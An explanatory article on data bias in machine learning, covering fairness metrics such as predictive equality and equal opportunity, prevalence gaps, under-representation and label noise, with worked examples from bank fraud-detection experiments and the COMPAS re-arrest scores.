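# Kinds of data bias affecting protected groups: prevalence differences, under-representation and label noise

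## Groups, labels and error rates

In machine learning, data bias is a property of a dataset that makes a model trained on it work better for some groups of people than for others. The groups are usually ones that discrimination law protects, such as those defined by age, sex or race. *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition, which identifies bias by its effect, whatever the cause. Data bias has several causes, which call for different remedies.

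Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, imagine two engineers. One has built a smile detector that misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. The other has a model that rates job candidates and seldom picks women. He also collects more records of women, but the model still seldom picks them, because its training scores, including the new ones, come from human assessors who marked women down.

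### From a record to a decision

A model that predicts whether an event will happen learns from records of past cases. Each record contains features, written X, which are what an organisation knows about a person when it has to decide, such as income or an e-mail address. It also contains a label, written Y, for the outcome that the model should predict. Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A record with Y = 1 is called "positive", which does not imply approval. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (Pombal, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) studies online applications to open accounts at a large European bank, where the positives are the fraudulent applications.

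The protected attribute, Z, sorts people into the groups being compared. Even if an organisation leaves Z out of the features, the model can still use information about it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that other features, called proxies, often predict Z in combination.

Most models produce a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that Y = 1 is more likely. To turn scores into decisions, somebody picks a threshold and flags everyone above it. A lower threshold flags more of the people for whom Y = 1, but also more of those for whom it is not. Practical limits often determine the threshold. The bank in the fraud study would accept wrongly flagging at most 5% of honest applicants. Public agencies often have money to act on only a few hundred people, so they rank everyone by score and select those at the top.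 *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), which presents a toolkit for fairness audits, describes this practice.

### One group's table

Suppose that 1,000 people from one group apply for a bank account, that 100 of them are fraudsters, and that the model flags 125 applications. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud (Y = 1) | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives | 100 |
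| Honest (Y = 0) | 45 false positives | 855 true negatives | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Four rates come out of this table, and they differ mainly in what they divide by.

- Prevalence is the share of the group that is positive: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest applicants whom the model flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of fraudsters whom it misses: 20 of 100, or 20%. The other 80% is the true positive rate, also called recall.
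- Precision is the share of flagged applicants who really are fraudsters: 80 of 125, or 64%.

An honest applicant in this group has a one in twenty chance of being blocked, yet more than a third of the people blocked are honest. Both rates count the same 45 honest applicants who were blocked. Accuracy is much less useful, because this model classifies 93.5% of the group correctly and a model that flagged nobody would still classify 90% correctly.

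### Whom an error hurts

Saleiro and colleagues offer a rule of thumb, which is to watch false positives when the intervention punishes and false negatives when it assists. When a bank blocks the accounts it flags for fraud, a false positive harms an applicant, while a false negative lets a fraudster through and costs the bank money. One of the projects they audited instead predicted which patients of an HIV clinic would drop out of treatment, so that staff could help them stay. A patient flagged by mistake gets some attention he did not need, but a patient missed by mistake goes without help and may stop treatment.

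Three common fairness criteria compare these rates across groups. In the formulas, Ŷ = 1 means the model flags the person, and a and b are two groups.

Predictive equality requires equal false positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, Z = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, Z = b). Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, apply it to defendants awaiting trial. There, it would require courts to detain the same proportion of each racial group among defendants who would not have committed a violent crime if released.

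Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, and so equal false negative rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, Z = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, Z = b). Hardt and colleagues assumed that the positive label marks something good, such as repaying a loan, so that people who would repay have the same chance of getting the loan whatever their group. In fraud detection the positive label marks fraud, so the same formula requires the bank to catch an equal share of each group's fraudsters and does not equalize an opportunity. Honest applicants are protected instead by predictive equality, which requires equal false positive rates across groups.

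Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = b). It ignores Y altogether. (Names vary. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call this statistical parity, a term that Saleiro and colleagues use for something else, an equal share for each group among the people flagged.)

A model can easily satisfy some of these criteria and fail others. If a second group of 1,000 applicants has 200 fraudsters, and the model flags 160 of them along with 40 of the 800 honest people, the FPR is again 5% and the FNR again 20%, so predictive equality and equal opportunity both hold. Demographic parity fails, since the model flags 200 people here and 125 in the first group. A perfect model would fail it too, with 200 flags against 100. This is one of two objections that Hardt and colleagues raise against demographic parity. The other is that a lender could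 satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it selected the same percentage of each. An advantage of demographic parity is that nobody needs to know the true outcomes. Equal opportunity does need correct labels, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes can be difficult or even impossible to collect.

Once an auditor has decided which error matters, there is still a choice of which rate to compare. Saleiro and colleagues also audited a city's plan to offer preventive help to the 150 people most likely to return to the criminal justice system, out of about 400,000. With so few places, the programme misses nearly everyone in every group, so they judged the FNR unsuitable. They instead used the false omission rate, the share of unflagged people who turn out positive, and found 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5%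 for white people. But removing 150 people from 400,000 changes little, so these figures are close to the prevalence in each group and reveal little about the model. *Case Study* (2020), on a similar programme of social services for people with repeated misdemeanours, makes this objection and compares the ratio of recall between groups. That seems the better choice, because even a small programme can equalise recall across groups.

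### The record and the truth

Every rate so far is accurate only if the labels are correct. Pombal and colleagues write P for the true distribution of features, labels and groups, and P* for the observed distribution. Suppose that 20 of the 45 flagged applicants labelled honest were in fact undetected fraudsters. The group then has 120 fraudsters, not the recorded 100, and 880 honest applicants, of whom the model wrongly flagged 25. The model's true FPR is 2.8%, and its precision is 80%. The model is better than its test results suggest, but the table alone cannot show this.

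Such gaps are common where the label stands in for something harder to observe. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of courts that measure crime by arrests. If the police are quicker to arrest members of one group for the same conduct, that group will look more criminal in the data than it is. Features can mislead in the same way. A credit history that counts only loans from formal banks understates the record of immigrants who borrowed and repaid informally.

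A surprising label is not necessarily wrong. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) separate surprising labels from wrong ones in a mathematical model of biased training data. Even the best possible classifier in their model disagrees with the true label with probability η, because the features do not fully determine the outcome. Separately, a biased assessor falsely changes positive labels in the disadvantaged group to negative ones with probability ν. Both kinds of label can look the same in the data, where a person who seems a good candidate on paper is labelled negative.

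### Two senses of "bias"

Researchers call data biased either because the data depend on the group or because they depart from the truth, and the two senses are easy to confuse. Pombal and colleagues use the first sense, calling a dataset biased if the distribution of its features or labels changes once the group, Z, is known. They also give formal conditions for the ways this can happen. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, gives the statistical definition of the second sense, a systematic distortion as opposed to random error that balances out on average. It also cites a definition from the International Organization for Standardization, in which bias is the degree to which a reference value "deviates from the truth".

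Labels can depend on the group without containing errors, and vice versa. In the earlier example, the two groups of 1,000 applicants contain 100 and 200 fraudsters. If investigators find every fraud, the recorded fraud rates are 10% and 20%, so the labels depend on the group but are all correct. If investigators miss half the fraud in the second group, the recorded rate is 10% in both, so the labels no longer depend on the group but 100 of them are wrong. An analyst who checked only for differences between groups would question the accurate records and accept the inaccurate ones.

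Neither sense settles whether the world the data describes is just. Mitchell and colleagues point out that even if crime could be measured perfectly, leaving the data free of statistical bias, crime rates would still reflect social conditions and decisions about what counts as a crime. Calling an accurately measured difference between groups a bias assumes that the difference ought not to exist. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explicitly states that this requires a moral premise, which no dataset can supply.

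### Six questions to put to a dataset

The descriptions "depends on the group" and "departs from the truth" are still too broad for choosing a remedy. Six plainer questions distinguish the cases more precisely.

- How many records does each group have? Unequal numbers are a group-size disparity.
- How many of each group's records are positive? A difference in the rate is a prevalence disparity.
- How well do the features reveal the outcome in each group? Pombal and colleagues mention fraudsters who pose as older people, for the larger credit line, and use fake e-mail addresses. A suspicious address then gives fraud away better among applicants who claim to be old, even if fraud is equally common at all ages. This is a class-conditional difference.
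- Are the recorded labels right? Errors are label noise, or label bias if they fall more heavily on one group.
- Did anyone observe the outcome for everybody? A lender never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. Labels that exist only for the people whom an earlier decision let through, or had tested, are selective labels.
- Will the pattern last? Fraudsters change their methods once a bank learns to spot them, and this adversarial evasion makes old records a poor guide.

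One dataset can have several of these troubles at once, and rival classifications draw the lines elsewhere.

### Three uses of "under-represented"

"Under-represented" has at least three meanings in this literature, and each kind of under-representation has a different effect on what a model learns. The first group in the example, with 100 fraudsters among 1,000 applicants, can illustrate all of them. If the bank has 20,000 applicants in total, this group makes up 5% of them.

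"Under-representation" sometimes just means that a group is small. A bank may hold a complete and accurate record of all 20,000 applications, and only 1,000 of them will be from the group. Suresh and Guttag use the same figure, a 5% minority, to argue that a model can serve a group worse even when the sample matches the population, because it has fewer examples to learn from. "Group-size disparity" is a clearer name for this. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, trace the confusion to the word "representative", which can mean either that a sample keeps the population's proportions or that it includes every part of the population, in whatever proportion. A sample that keeps the proportions may contain very few members of a small group, and deliberately adding more members covers the group better but changes the proportions.

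The term "under-representation" is best kept for a stricter use, in which a group's share of the records falls below its share of the population that the model will serve. For example, Suresh and Guttag report that about 45% of the 1.2 million labelled pictures in ImageNet came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Ceccon and colleagues use this sense in their experiments, where they delete a chosen fraction of the disadvantaged group's training records. If the bank lost half of the group's 1,000 records at random, about 50 frauds and 450 honest applications would remain. The group's share would drop from 5% to 2.6%, but its prevalence would stay at about 10%. Real losses may be less random, and the remaining records may then also be untypical of the group.

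Blum and Stangl use "under-representation bias" in a different sense. In their model, positives are people who deserve the job or the loan. Each positive from the disadvantaged group stays in the data only with probability β, while every negative stays. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) uses the term the same way. "Missing positives" would be a more accurate name. With β at one half, the example group keeps about 50 of its 100 positives and all 900 negatives. Its recorded prevalence falls from 10% to 5.3%, but it still supplies 4.8% of the bank's records, so counting each group's records would reveal almost nothing wrong.

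## Account-opening fraud: a classification tested by experiment

Researchers disagree about whether unfair predictions come from the data or the algorithm, so some repair the training records, while others constrain the algorithm's training or adjust its thresholds afterwards. Pombal and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, argued at a 2022 workshop on machine learning in finance that unfairness comes from the data and the algorithm in combination.

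To test this, the researchers needed datasets whose bias they knew exactly. They wrote a short list of conditions, each with a formula, added the conditions to a bank's records in separate experiments, and trained ordinary models on the altered records. Other researchers have since reused the list, sometimes with different formulas. The list is a good starting point for classifying data biases, but several of its formulas do not match their descriptions.

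### The formulas

P[X,Y] is the distribution of features and labels over all records, and P[X,Y|Z] is their distribution within one group. The sign ≠ means a statistically significant difference. The list below is from Pombal and colleagues, with the names of the biases adjusted slightly.

- Base condition: P[X,Y] ≠ P[X,Y|Z]. Features and labels, taken together, depend on the group.
- Prevalence disparity: P[Y] ≠ P[Y|Z]. Some parts of a city, for instance, have more crime than others.
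- Class-conditional difference: P[X|Y] ≠ P[X|Y,Z]. Among people with the same label, the features depend on the group.
- Noisy labels: P\*[Y|X,Z] ≠ P[Y|X,Z]. For people of the same group with the same features, the observed labels (P\*) differ from the true ones (P).
- Group-size disparity: P[Z=z] ≠ 1/N, where N is the number of groups.
- Train-test disparity: BC(train) ≠ BC(test), where BC is the set of bias conditions that a dataset satisfies.

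They call the last two "extensions" because either can affect fairness without making features or labels depend on the group. They write that prevalence disparity, class-conditional difference and noisy labels all imply the base condition.

For prevalence disparity and class-conditional difference this is correct, and something stronger is true. The product rule of probability gives

P[X,Y|Z] = P[Y|Z] · P[X|Y,Z].

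For example, the share of a group who are fraudsters with fake e-mail addresses equals the share who are fraudsters times the share of those fraudsters whose addresses are fake. If neither factor depends on the group, neither does the product. Conversely, if features and labels have the same joint distribution in every group, summing over the features shows that prevalence is equal across groups, and dividing by prevalence shows that the class-conditional distributions are too. So the base condition holds exactly when there is a prevalence disparity, a class-conditional difference or both.

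The two differences cannot cancel out. Suppose that 2% of one group are fraudsters and half of them use fake addresses, while 1% of another group are fraudsters and all of them do. Fraudsters with fake addresses make up 1% of each group. But fraudsters with genuine addresses make up 1% of the first group and none of the second, so the joint distributions still differ. (All this concerns the distributions themselves. In a small sample, a statistical test can detect the overall difference and miss both of its parts.)

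### Where the formulas go wrong

The formula for class-conditional difference covers more cases than the idea behind it. Pombal and colleagues illustrate the idea with one group whose fraudsters are easy to tell from honest applicants and another whose fraudsters are not. But the formula would also be satisfied if older applicants, honest or fraudulent, were more likely to give a landline number and landlines had nothing to do with fraud, even though neither group would be harder to judge. Nearly every real protected attribute would satisfy the formula for some feature, so satisfying it is weak evidence of a problem. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) uses a name closer to the idea, "separability disparity", but gives it the formula of the base condition, which a simple difference in prevalence also satisfies.

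The claim about noisy labels is mistaken. A counterexample is a bank where group membership is unrelated to applicants' features and true labels, and a clerk mislabels one application in ten at random. The observed labels differ from the true ones, so the noise formula holds. But the errors affect both groups equally, so features and observed labels still have the same distribution in each, and the base condition fails. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper on fraud models that influence their own future data, repeats the claim.

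Their verbal description, in which some members of a protected group have wrong labels, suggests that they were thinking of errors that are more common in one group than another. Such errors can make the labels depend on the group, but they can also hide a dependence, as in the earlier example of investigators who miss half of one group's fraud and so make two different fraud rates look equal. The mistake confuses dependence on the group with departure from the truth, the two senses of bias.

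*The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) applies the scheme to face and X-ray images but drops this distinction. It defines noisy targets as P(Y|X) ≠ P(Y|X,A), where A is the group. The formula doesn't include the true label, so even accurate records satisfy it whenever people with the same features have different outcomes in different groups.

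Label errors in one direction can satisfy several conditions at once. Suppose groups A and B each have 100,000 applicants, including 1,000 fraudsters, and the bank wrongly records 1,000 honest members of group A as fraudsters. A's recorded fraud rate is then 2% and B's is 1%, which is an observed prevalence disparity. Half of A's recorded fraudsters have the features of honest people, which is a class-conditional difference. An analyst who found these two conditions could easily overlook the wrong labels that produced them.

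The size formula tests for unequal numbers, so it can miss under-representation, which would be P\*[Z=z] < P[Z=z]. For example, if a clinic whose patients are 80% women compiles a dataset that is half women and half men, women are under-represented but the formula detects no disparity.

The train-test formula also misses some changes, because it compares only which conditions hold, not their direction or size. If group A has twice group B's fraud rate in training and half of it in testing, there is a prevalence disparity both times, so the formula detects no change. It also does not detect when fraudsters change their methods in the same way in every group. Comparing the full distributions, P(train)[X,Y,Z] ≠ P(test)[X,Y,Z], would detect both changes.

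### Injecting bias into a bank's records

The experiments used more than 500,000 applications that a European bank received online over eight months, about 1% of them fraudulent. Pombal and colleagues trained models on the first six months and tested them on the last two, because a bank would have to judge new applications with a model trained on earlier ones. The data are private. *Fairness-Aware Data Valuation for Supervised Learning* (2023), which also uses an account-opening dataset of this size and period, withholds further details to protect the client's privacy.

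For each setting, they added an artificial protected attribute to the real records, which put every applicant in group A or group B, and sometimes two artificial features as well. Studying artificial groups rather than the applicants' real ages or sexes let them decide exactly how the group was related to everything else. Because the added columns were partly random, they generated them ten times, giving ten datasets per setting.

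The experimenters trained six algorithms on each dataset. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, and a decision tree applies a sequence of tests to them. A random forest averages many trees, while XGBoost and LightGBM build trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The sixth was a small neural network. None of the algorithms was designed to account for fairness. The experimenters ran each algorithm with 50 randomly chosen configurations, for a total of 3,000 models per setting, and compared models with and without access to the group column.

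They measured detection as the share of fraud caught when the model flagged 5% of honest applicants, the most the bank allowed. With fraud at 1% of applications, even a model that caught every fraudster at this threshold would block about five honest people for each fraudster.

The researchers measured fairness by dividing group A's error rate by group B's, once for false positives and once for false negatives. They counted a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair, following the "80% rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. They plotted only the model that caught the most fraud on each of the ten datasets, because a bank would probably use that one. XGBoost's results were identical to LightGBM's, and decision trees performed too poorly to include, so the main comparison covers four algorithms.

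### Group size

The first hypothesis (H1) was that unequal group sizes alone do not threaten fairness. A weighted coin flip assigned each applicant to a group, so the groups differed only in size, with group A making up 50%, 90% or 99% of the records.

On average the models were fair to both groups, but when one group was small, a model could be fair on one of the ten datasets and very unfair to either group on another.

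When a group is small, a model can fail the 80% rule by chance. If a quarter of the applications fell in the two test months, a group with a 1% share would have about 1,250 applicants in the test and only 12 or so fraudsters. Suppose a model ignores the group and misses half of all fraud. About two times in five, it will by chance miss fewer than five or more than seven of the 12 fraudsters, and so fail the rule. A bank that ran one audit on one dataset could not tell this from discrimination. Imbalanced data can also make such ratios harder to interpret. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (2024) finds that imbalance affects how fairness measures behave, including predictive equality and equal opportunity, though these two less than some others.

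Averages near equality are expected under H1 because members of the small group are a random sample of all applicants. Whatever a model learns from the large group applies equally well to them. By design, H1 excludes differences between the minority and the majority, which are the usual concern about minorities.

*Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) analyses what happens when the groups do differ and a model is trained on their pooled data without group membership as an input. Let η_A and η_B be the probabilities of a positive label in each group, given the same features. Increasing B's share of the data shifts the model's predicted log-odds, at each combination of features, in proportion to η_B − η_A. For a coin-flip attribute this difference is zero everywhere, so group size has no effect. If people with the same features have different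 outcomes in the two groups, the model's predictions are closer to the larger group's pattern. Under certain assumptions about where the groups differ, the gap in true positive rates then grows at least in proportion to the amount by which the larger group's share exceeds one half.

They also simulated this with logistic regression on 6,000 records, with half of each group positive, shrinking group B from 3,000 records to 60. The gap in true positive rates generally widened, while overall performance changed little. So group size can matter even when prevalence is equal, provided the groups differ in some other way. Pombal and colleagues' heading for their result, "Group size disparities do not threaten fairness", is too general, though the text beneath it correctly limits the finding to groups with identical distributions.

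### Prevalence

To test the second hypothesis (H2), the experimenters made fraud two or four times as common in group A as in group B. They predicted that A would have higher error rates, but only its false positive rate (FPR) was higher, meaning that honest applicants in A were blocked more often than those in B. Its false negative rate (FNR) was lower, meaning that fraudsters in A were caught more often.

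This happens because a model with access to applicants' group will use it to predict fraud. Suppose 1.6% of applicants in group A and 0.4% in group B are fraudsters, and an application has features that are ten times as common among fraudsters as among honest people. The chance that it is fraudulent is about 14% if it comes from group A and about 4% if it comes from group B. With a threshold of 10%, the bank blocks the applicant from A and accepts the one from B. Across all applicants, the bank catches a larger share of fraudsters in A than in B, but also blocks a larger share of honest applicants in A.

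The opposite movements can occur even when a classifier is calibrated, meaning that its scores match the real frequency of fraud. In the example, both scores are exactly right, and the error rates still diverge. The movements therefore don't show that the classifier is uncalibrated, although Pombal and colleagues interpret them that way. A formula they quote from research on predicting re-arrest shows that unequal prevalence forces some such compromise on any imperfect model.

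Hiding applicants' group from the model was enough to balance the error rates, and so was equalising the groups' fraud rates in the training data.

Hiding the group worked in large part because the attribute was artificial. In this experiment group membership depends only on the label, so honest members of A and B have the same features on average, as do fraudsters in the two groups. A model that sees only those features must flag honest members of both groups at the same rate, and likewise fraudsters. Real groups are rarely this similar. Kamalaruban (2024), in *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models*, removed gender and other sensitive attributes from synthetic card-payment and similar transaction data and found no improvement, probably because other features served as proxies.

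When fraud rates differ between groups, any feature that helps to detect fraud also gives a little information about the group. A procedure that removes all such information, including proxies, will therefore remove some of what the model needs. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tests procedures of this kind on seven prediction tasks, with prevalence gaps left as they were or altered by deleting records. According to its subtitle, removing demographic information "can create new bias".

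It is also unclear how strongly prevalence differences drive unfairness when the protected attribute is realistic. Jesus and colleagues published synthetic versions of bank fraud data with age as the attribute. To their surprise, models trained on the version with a fivefold gap in fraud rates were about as unfair as those trained on the version with a twofold gap. Age is related to many other features, which may have mattered more than the fraud rates.

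Pombal and colleagues also planned to inject the disparity into the training data alone and then into the test data alone, but they do not cover this in their discussion of the results. The FPR is measured only among honest people and the FNR only among fraudsters, so changing the proportion of fraudsters in the test data should leave both rates almost unchanged. Any substantial effect on them should therefore come from the training data.

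### Features that work better for one group

In the third experiment (H3), the two groups had the same size and fraud rate. The experimenters added two artificial features, drawn from a separate bell-shaped distribution for each of the four combinations of group and label. Fraudsters and honest applicants formed well-separated clusters in group B, but their clusters overlapped in group A, as if A's fraudsters had learned to pass for honest applicants.

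This time both error rates were higher for group A, as the models missed more of its fraudsters and blocked more of its honest applicants. Fraud in group A was harder to recognise, so honest applicants and fraudsters received similar scores, and a threshold that caught a reasonable number of the fraudsters also blocked many honest applicants.

Neither of the remedies from H2 helped. There was no prevalence gap to equalise, and removing the group column widened the FPR gap. A likely reason is that a model with the group column can learn to use the two features for B but not for A. Without that column, it has to use the features the same way for everyone, so it flags honest applicants in A for values that indicate fraud only in B.

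Separate thresholds would not fully solve the problem either. Raising the threshold for A would wrongly flag fewer of its honest applicants, but it would also let through more of its fraudsters, and A already had the higher FNR. To improve both error rates, the bank would need features that reveal fraud in group A.

A bank could find out which situation it faces by comparing FPR and FNR between groups. If one group has the higher FPR and the other the higher FNR, as in H2, hiding the attribute or equalising prevalence is worth trying. If one group has the higher rate on both, as in H3, those remedies may be useless or harmful. Real data may well mix the two patterns, however.

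### Wrong labels

The last hypothesis (H4) was that wrong labels can harm a group or help it. In the harmful version, both groups began with the same fraud rate. The experimenters then relabelled randomly chosen honest members of A as fraudsters in the training data, until A appeared to have twice as much fraud as B. They left the test labels correct.

The models blocked more of A's honest applicants, and for LightGBM the gap in FPR was wider than when A actually had twice as much fraud. Pombal and colleagues attribute this to two effects of the false labels. They make A look more fraudulent than it is, and they make A's records less informative, which lowers precision in that group. The second effect is large because fraud is rare. If 1% of A's members are fraudsters, relabelling 1% of the honest ones as fraudsters makes about half of A's recorded fraudsters innocent.

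In the helpful version, the true fraud rate was twice as high in A. The experimenters relabelled randomly chosen fraudsters in A as honest until the recorded rates were equal. The resulting models tended to satisfy both predictive equality and equal opportunity. These errors do much less damage to the records, since a few hundred mislabelled fraudsters hardly change the features of a hundred thousand honest applicants. Their main effect is to cancel the difference in prevalence, much as resampling would. *Fair-OBNC* (2024) develops the idea into a method that chooses which labels to correct to balance the classes across groups. On fraud data, its results were comparable to those of prevalence sampling.

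Changing positives to negatives helped here because it offset an existing gap, so the direction of the flips alone does not determine who benefits. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) changed labels in the same direction where there was little existing gap, and this created one. They trained a neural network to recognise dense breast tissue in about 192,000 mammograms, grouped by the manufacturer of the scanner. In one group at a time, they took 30% of the patients in the second-densest of four categories and relabelled their images as not dense.

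Relabelling images in the smallest group, those from Fujifilm scanners, lowered that group's true positive rate from 92% to 75% and the other two groups' rates by less than one percentage point. The researchers then repeated the test with three randomly assigned groups. Relabelling images in one of these groups barely affected any group when they chose the threshold using correct labels. When they chose it using labels with the same errors, all three groups' true positive rates fell by about nine percentage points.

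The network apparently learned a separate, mistaken rule for Fujifilm images because it could recognise them. It could not tell which images belonged to a random group, so the error spread across all the images. The artificial groups in the harmful version of H4 are also random, so a model can link the false labels to group A only if it is given the group column.

Ceccon and colleagues found a similar pattern with real protected attributes, which they withheld from their models. They relabelled every positive in the disadvantaged group as negative. In a set of chest X-rays, the gap in true positive rates between men and women rose from 1 percentage point to 48. In an employment dataset, the gap between white people and others rose only from 5 points to 9, partly because the white group's rate fell as well. A classifier could tell the sexes apart almost perfectly from the X-rays, but it predicted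 race much less well from the employment data. When the researchers removed the strongest proxies from two of their datasets, label errors widened the gap less. So hiding the attribute gives real protection against biased labels only if the remaining features are poor proxies for it.

H4 is a weaker guide to selective labels, the problem it was meant to imitate. When a bank blocks applications and later records them as fraud, the honest applicants it mislabels are those who looked suspicious. The label errors therefore depend on the features and confirm the model's existing mistakes, whereas random flips do neither. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* imitates the problem more closely by feeding a model's own flags back into its training data.

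### Data and algorithm together

Pombal and colleagues conclude that unfairness comes from the combination of data and model. Their best evidence is that random forests were the fairest models in H2, where the group was directly linked to fraud, but the least fair and most erratic in H3, where the link ran through other features. Algorithms differed in fairness within each setting, and their ranking changed between settings, so neither the data nor the algorithm alone would explain these results.

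The two do not contribute equally in every setting, though. When prevalence differed between groups, all the algorithms erred in the same direction and varied only in degree. A bank with such data could reduce the gap by changing algorithms but could not expect to reverse it.

The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from one bank's records at one threshold, with artificial groups. The paper summarises each result by the median and range of ten models, but doesn't test whether the differences between algorithms could be due to chance. The reversal for random forests should be replicated on other data before anyone chooses an algorithm because of it. Sérgio Jesus, the lead author of *Turning the Tables*, has since used bank fraud data to develop a method for stress-testing models under different bias scenarios. INESC TEC's *How can we measure the fairness of an AI system?* reports that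 the thesis behind it won a prize in 2026.

Schweighofer and colleagues provide independent support for the general claim by changing the model while keeping the data the same. They averaged the predictions of ten neural networks trained on the same photographs of faces, a standard way to improve accuracy. When the networks predicted whether a person was over or under 40, averaging widened the gap in true positive rates between men and women by 1.7 percentage points. When they predicted sex, averaging narrowed the gap between older and younger people by 0.7 points. Accuracy improved in both tasks, so neither the improvement nor the use of averaging was enough to predict whether the gap would widen or narrow.

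## Re-arrest prediction: when groups differ in prevalence

Pombal and colleagues created the prevalence gaps in their bank data by making fraud two or four times as common in one group. The best-known dispute over a gap that was already in the data began in 2016 and concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to help decide whether to hold people in jail before trial.

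### ProPublica and Northpointe

The news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and checked which defendants had a new arrest within two years. It treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of re-arrest. The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* give these rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
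| Prevalence (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among people with no new arrest, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a score of 5 or more. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that error rates were the wrong measure. It preferred precision, which was similar in the two groups, so a high score meant about the same chance of re-arrest for a black defendant as for a white one. ProPublica answered that similar precision might satisfy the tool's customers, mainly judges, but that a defendant wrongly classified as a future criminal would see it very differently.

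The prevalence figures in the table are too high. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake with a cutoff date left too many re-arrested people in the data, which raised the overall re-arrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also distorts precision, but it hardly affects the two error rates that started the dispute. Each error rate is a share of people with the same outcome, and extra re-arrested people don't much change the share of them who had low scores.

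### Equal precision, unequal errors

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that arithmetic connects Northpointe's defence and ProPublica's complaint. For a group of N people, p is the prevalence and PPV is the precision.

- The group has pN positives, and the tool flags all of them except the share FNR. That makes p(1 − FNR)N true positives.
- Among flagged people, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Multiplying the true positives by this ratio gives the number of false positives.
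- Dividing the false positives by the (1 − p)N negatives gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

Suppose that precision is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.4 in both of two groups. With a prevalence of 40%, the FPR is 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 26.7%. With a prevalence of 20%, it is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 10%. Counting people gives the same answer:

| Per 1,000 people | Prevalence 40% | Prevalence 20% |
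|---|---|---|
| Positives | 400 | 200 |
| True positives (60% of positives) | 240 | 120 |
| Everyone flagged (precision 0.6) | 400 | 200 |
| False positives | 160 | 80 |
| Negatives | 600 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 160/600 = 26.7% | 80/800 = 10% |

The first group has twice as many false positives, and fewer negatives among whom to spread them.

In ProPublica's table, the FPR for black defendants is 1.91 times the FPR for white defendants. The equation splits this ratio into three factors: 1.63 from the difference in prevalence, 1.38 from the tool's lower FNR for black defendants, and 0.85 from its slightly higher precision for them. If precision and FNR had been equal for both groups, the ratio would still have been 1.63.

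When prevalence differs between groups, an imperfect tool generally must also differ between them in at least one of precision, FPR and FNR. Equalising the FPR while keeping precision equal can greatly raise a group's FNR. In the invented example, lowering the first group's FPR to 10% this way would raise its FNR from 40% to 77.5%. Chouldechova calculates that the same policy in Broward County would raise the FNR for black defendants from 28% to about 70%.

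Chouldechova suggests that it may sometimes be better to let precision differ, for instance by using a separate cutoff for each group. Even a small difference in precision allows a much wider range of error rates. In the bank example in the first section, both error rates were the same across groups, while precision was 64% in one group and 80% in the other. The drawback is that a flag then means something different for each group, and a judge who knows this has a reason to take the defendant's group into account.

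The equation allows a tool to meet all three requirements even when prevalence differs, provided it never flags a negative. Precision is then 100% and the FPR is zero in every group, and the FNR can be equal too. A tool that flags only cases that are certain to be positive could do this while missing many positives.

### Calibrated scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, closed this loophole by considering the scores themselves, before anyone applies a cutoff. They asked when a score can meet three conditions:

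- Calibration within groups: in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 are positive, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: negatives have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the positive class: positives have the same average score in each group.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or prevalence is equal. The proof is short. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to its number of positives. If negatives average u and positives average v, then

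(1 − p)u + pv = p, and so, unless u is zero, (1 − v)/u = (1 − p)/p.

The balance conditions require u and v to be the same in both groups. The left side is then also the same, so p must be the same in both groups. The only exception is u = 0, which makes v = 1 and means prediction is perfect.

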